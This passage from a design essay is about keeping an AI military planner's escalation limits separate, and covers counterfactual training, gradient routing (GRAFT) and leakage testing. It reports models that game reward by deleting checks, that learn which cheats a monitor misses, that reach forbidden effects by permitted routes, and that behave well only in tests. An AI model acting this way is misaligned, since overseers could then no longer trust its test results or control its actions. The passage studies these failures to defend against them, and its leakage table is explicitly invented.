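Written instructions are the easiest measure to apply. In the wargame by Elbaum and Panter, asking the model to weigh its objectives against unwanted enemy reactions lowered the average escalation score by 28 percent, while a 50-word summary of escalation theory lowered it by only 8 percent. But a lower average does not show that a planner's limits are separate, because the planner can escalate less overall and still treat one enemy breach as permission to drop every limit.

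Training on pairs of episodes is more direct. The designers write two versions of the same situation that differ in only one breach, such as whether Brenn has hit a power station. In that pair, the correct answer changes for power stations and stays the same for the other three limits. Each of the four breaches can be added to any of the eight combinations of the other three, so 32 kinds of pair cover every case.

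In such a set, all 16 combinations are equally common. A policy that releases everything after any breach gets only 36 of the 64 decisions right, or 56 percent, compared with 98.5 percent on the training set described earlier. In 2019 Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues tried a similar method on film reviews. They had people rewrite the reviews with as few changes as possible so that praise became criticism or the reverse. Programs trained only on the original reviews did badly on the rewritten ones, while those trained on both did well on both. No comparable result exists for campaign planners.

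The pairs take skill to write, because one breach changes many reports. After an attack on a power station, the reports should also mention blackouts and repair crews. If the pairs always describe the breach in the same words, the planner may learn to respond to the wording instead of the event. Training on the pairs would also give the planner a false estimate of how often breaches occur together, so its forecasts need separate training on realistic wars.

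Penalising a model for crossing a limit can lead it to cross that limit in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a language model to combine given numbers into a target sum. The model also returned the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by substituting a test that always passed, or by deleting the rule that it must use each number once. The automatic monitor caught only the substituted tests. When the researchers penalised every cheat the monitor caught, the model stopped substituting tests but deleted the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts, so anyone relying on the monitor would have wrongly thought the cheating had stopped.

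Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that confines what the model learns from cheating to a removable part of the network. They add two groups of neurons. Attempts that the monitor flags change only the first group, while other attempts can change both. After training, the researchers delete the first group. Before the deletion, the model substituted tests in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model they started with. When the researchers added and deleted the neurons without directing the learning, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts.

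Aldora could use the method on attempts to cross a limit that is still in force. The results so far come from short tasks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained by trial and error, and from one larger experiment in which a model learned from recorded examples. The method can fail if the removable part learns only the violations the monitor catches. In some tests, the method also left the model worse at its main task than a penalty did.

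Aldora's planner must also be able to attack satellites once Brenn has done so. A more ambitious design would keep the skills for each kind of attack in a separate part of the network and switch that part on only after the matching limit lapsed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, show that training can confine knowledge in this way. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, directed what it learned from the labelled Spanish to one part of the network, and then deleted that part. They left the rest of the Spanish unlabelled, so it could affect the whole network. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words) taught the rest of the model only as much as 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent as many, would have in ordinary training. With up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, this figure stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent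 for their largest model in that test.

In a separate test on Wikipedia, the method slowed training by about 5 to 6 percent. Both tests used models far smaller than current language models. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in a prompt, and intelligence reports about Brenn's satellites might have the same effect.

Attacks on satellites and on power stations also draw on the same skills, such as timing and the allocation of forces. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried similar confinement to isolate text that a model had memorised, and the model performed worse even before any deletion. The paper concludes that some neurons have to learn from all the data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a type of network already made up of many small "experts". Dangerous material changes only the designated experts and the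 routers that choose among them, while the shared parts stay frozen. That design may suit four separable skills better, but Aldora would still have to test all 16 combinations of parts switched on and off. For now, a shield is the better-founded choice, with confinement run alongside it as an experiment.

### The officer who approves the release

A human can merge the limits even if every machine keeps them separate, just as one confirmed attack can bias analysts towards finding another. Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover manual systems as well as computers, and the definition of a firewall applies unchanged to the officer. The officer should reach the same decision on the satellite evidence whether or not Brenn has hit a power station.

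The separate teams suggested for the two-breach rule would help here too, with a different officer for each counterpart. Aldora could test the arrangement in exercises by giving the same satellite file to many officers and telling half of them about an attack on a power station. If that half confirmed a breach more often, knowing about the attack would be affecting the officers' judgment despite the firewall.

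Four officers cost more than one and may take longer to decide. No one can keep a minister from hearing that part of the country has lost power. But Aldora can require the minister to name the act against a satellite that justifies the release, which at least makes it harder to cite Brenn's general conduct.

### One enemy act that breaches two limits

A missile strike on a power station deep inside Aldora stays in the history whether the purge is for power stations or for the border line, so both limits lapse even though neither firewall has failed.

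Indirect effects are harder to classify. Suppose the power station supplied the centre that controls Aldora's satellites, and Aldora loses contact with them for a day. If a counterpart covers every act that disables satellites, Brenn has breached it. But if 8 of Aldora's 20 power stations supply some part of the satellite network, 40 percent of attacks spread evenly across all 20 would release the satellite limit, and Brenn might not know which stations those were. The designers would have unintentionally created a partial link between the two limits.

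If the counterpart covers only direct attacks on satellites, Brenn can disable the satellites by cutting their power and lose only the protection of its own power stations. A workable compromise is to define the counterpart by target and list in advance a few facilities that count as part of the satellite network, such as the control centre and its own power supply. Brenn can respect that list only if Aldora publishes it, but Brenn would then also learn which targets matter most.

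### The same effect by a permitted route

Aldora's planner can exploit the same ambiguity. After Brenn hits a power station, the planner is allowed to strike Brenn's power stations but not its satellites. It could choose the stations that supply Brenn's satellite control centres. The satellites would stop working, even though the planner had stayed within its permissions and every firewall had held. Brenn would reasonably see this as a cross-limit response.

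Rushby criticises older security rules on similar grounds, because it is easy to build an obviously insecure system that satisfies their wording. The experiment by Ward and colleagues shows how training can produce this behaviour. If a planner loses points for attacking satellites directly, training can push it towards an indirect method that carries no penalty.

Aldora could forbid the planner to disable satellites by any means. The shield would then have to forecast each strike's indirect effects. Because those forecasts would be probabilities, the rule could not be enforced exactly, as an absolute rule can be. The rule might also prohibit most strikes on power stations, since a modern power grid supplies almost everything.

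A test can at least show whether the planner is using a released limit to get at targets that another limit still protects. Suppose 3 of Brenn's 20 power stations supply its satellite control centres. A planner picking one station at random would choose one of those three 15 percent of the time. If it chose one of them 60 percent of the time, it might be trying to disable the satellites, or those stations might just be the most valuable. To find out which, the designers could rerun the scenario with generators at the control centres, so that a power cut no longer affected the satellites. If the rate fell back to 15 percent, the planner had been using the released limit to get at the satellites. The commander could then remove those stations from the target list.

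### The leakage table

In the main test, the enemy breaches one counterpart limit at a time, and the designers record what the planner proposes under each of its own limits. As in the experiment on merging, the act being tested should be militarily useful in every trial. The designers should record proposals before the shield removes any, because otherwise the results would reflect the shield's filtering as well as the planner's choices.

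The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the number of trials, out of 300, in which the planner proposed the act in that column.

| Counterpart breached | Strike power stations | Attack satellites | Strike beyond the border line | Mine the strait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Power stations | 246 | 4 | 45 | 0 |
| Satellites | 0 | 171 | 3 | 0 |
| Border line | 36 | 2 | 228 | 0 |
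| Strait | 0 | 21 | 0 | 9 |

The planner may use the limit that matches the breach, which accounts for the 246, 171, 228 and 9. The other 12 cells below the top row measure leakage once we subtract what the planner does when Brenn has breached nothing.

The planner has partly grouped the limits on power stations and the border line, which its designers kept separate. After an attack on a power station, it proposes striking beyond the line in 15 percent of trials, and after a breach of the line, it proposes attacking power stations in 12 percent. After Brenn mines the strait, the planner attacks satellites in 7 percent of trials, compared with 1 percent when there has been no breach, so about 6 percentage points are leakage. This leakage runs only from mining to satellites. The other 1 percent is a separate fault, since it occurs without any breach.

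Small differences between conditions are weak evidence. The planner struck beyond the line three times after a breach over satellites and never when there was no breach. If the true rates were equal, all three strikes would still fall in the satellite-breach trials one time in eight. The zero counts for mining the strait are also weak evidence, because the planner hardly ever mines it even with permission. The designers should repeat those trials in a scenario where mines would not stop Aldora's own trade.

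Across the 12 cells, the planner crossed a limit in 111 of 3,600 trials, but this average of 3.1 percent hides a rate of 15 percent in one cell.

### How many trials are enough

Even a planner that never fails in testing may have a low rate of leakage. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 percent. After 300 trials without a failure, the designers can therefore exclude a rate above 1 percent with about 95 percent confidence. The 12 pairs need 3,600 trials in all. If none of them produces a failure, the same confidence covers the whole set, because a single pair with a rate above 1 percent would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. The top row and the four matching cells bring the full table to 6,000 trials.

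A single trial could count towards three pairs if it made three forbidden acts equally attractive, which would reduce the 3,600 trials to 1,200. But a planner that has found a good target beyond the border line may not look for a satellite, so leaving satellites alone would be weak evidence that it was observing the limit on them.

If one trial fails, the designers need 473 trials for that pair to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, and if two fail, they need 628. They have to set the number of trials before they start, because otherwise they could keep adding trials until the result suited them.

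The trials must also be independent. If the designers run each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the planner always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent results. If none of those is a failure, they can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. Existing wargames are smaller still. Elbaum and Panter ran each version of theirs ten times, and with the de-escalation prompt no country used nuclear weapons in any run. Ten such runs rule out only nuclear use in more than 26 percent of runs.

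### Why a clean table is not proof

The table covers only single breaches, but Brenn may breach two or three counterparts. The planner described earlier that went wrong only after three breaches would show no failures in the table. Testing every limit that remains in force after two or three breaches adds 16 cases, or 4,800 trials. With forty limits, single breaches alone require 468,000 trials for 1,560 pairs, and nobody could test all the combinations.

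The 1 percent figure also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. If the designers drew all 300 from wars that began with a border dispute, the result is weak evidence about a naval war or a weapon that none of the scenarios included.

A later update can change the planner's behaviour too. *NOMOS* reports that a checker built on a language model performed worse when its developers swapped the underlying model. Small changes to the instructions may matter as much. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words cut the escalation score by more than half. Aldora would need to repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or the software that prepares its reports.

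Finally, a planner that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Ward and colleagues show in a simple case how training can teach a model what its overseers will notice. They rewarded a small model for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, then penalised it whenever a monitor caught one. The monitor missed "indeed", so the model learned to use that word consistently. A planner trained under penalties might similarly learn which features distinguish an exercise from a war. More trials of the same kind would not expose such a planner, because it would pass them all.

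The designers can make tests harder to recognise by copying the reports from a real operation and changing one breach. They would have to keep the altered copies away from the officers running the operation. The shield is the better safeguard against this failure, because it applies the same four entries in an exercise and in a war. It would stop a planner that had passed every test from attacking a satellite, as long as Aldora's staff had matched the target to the right limit.
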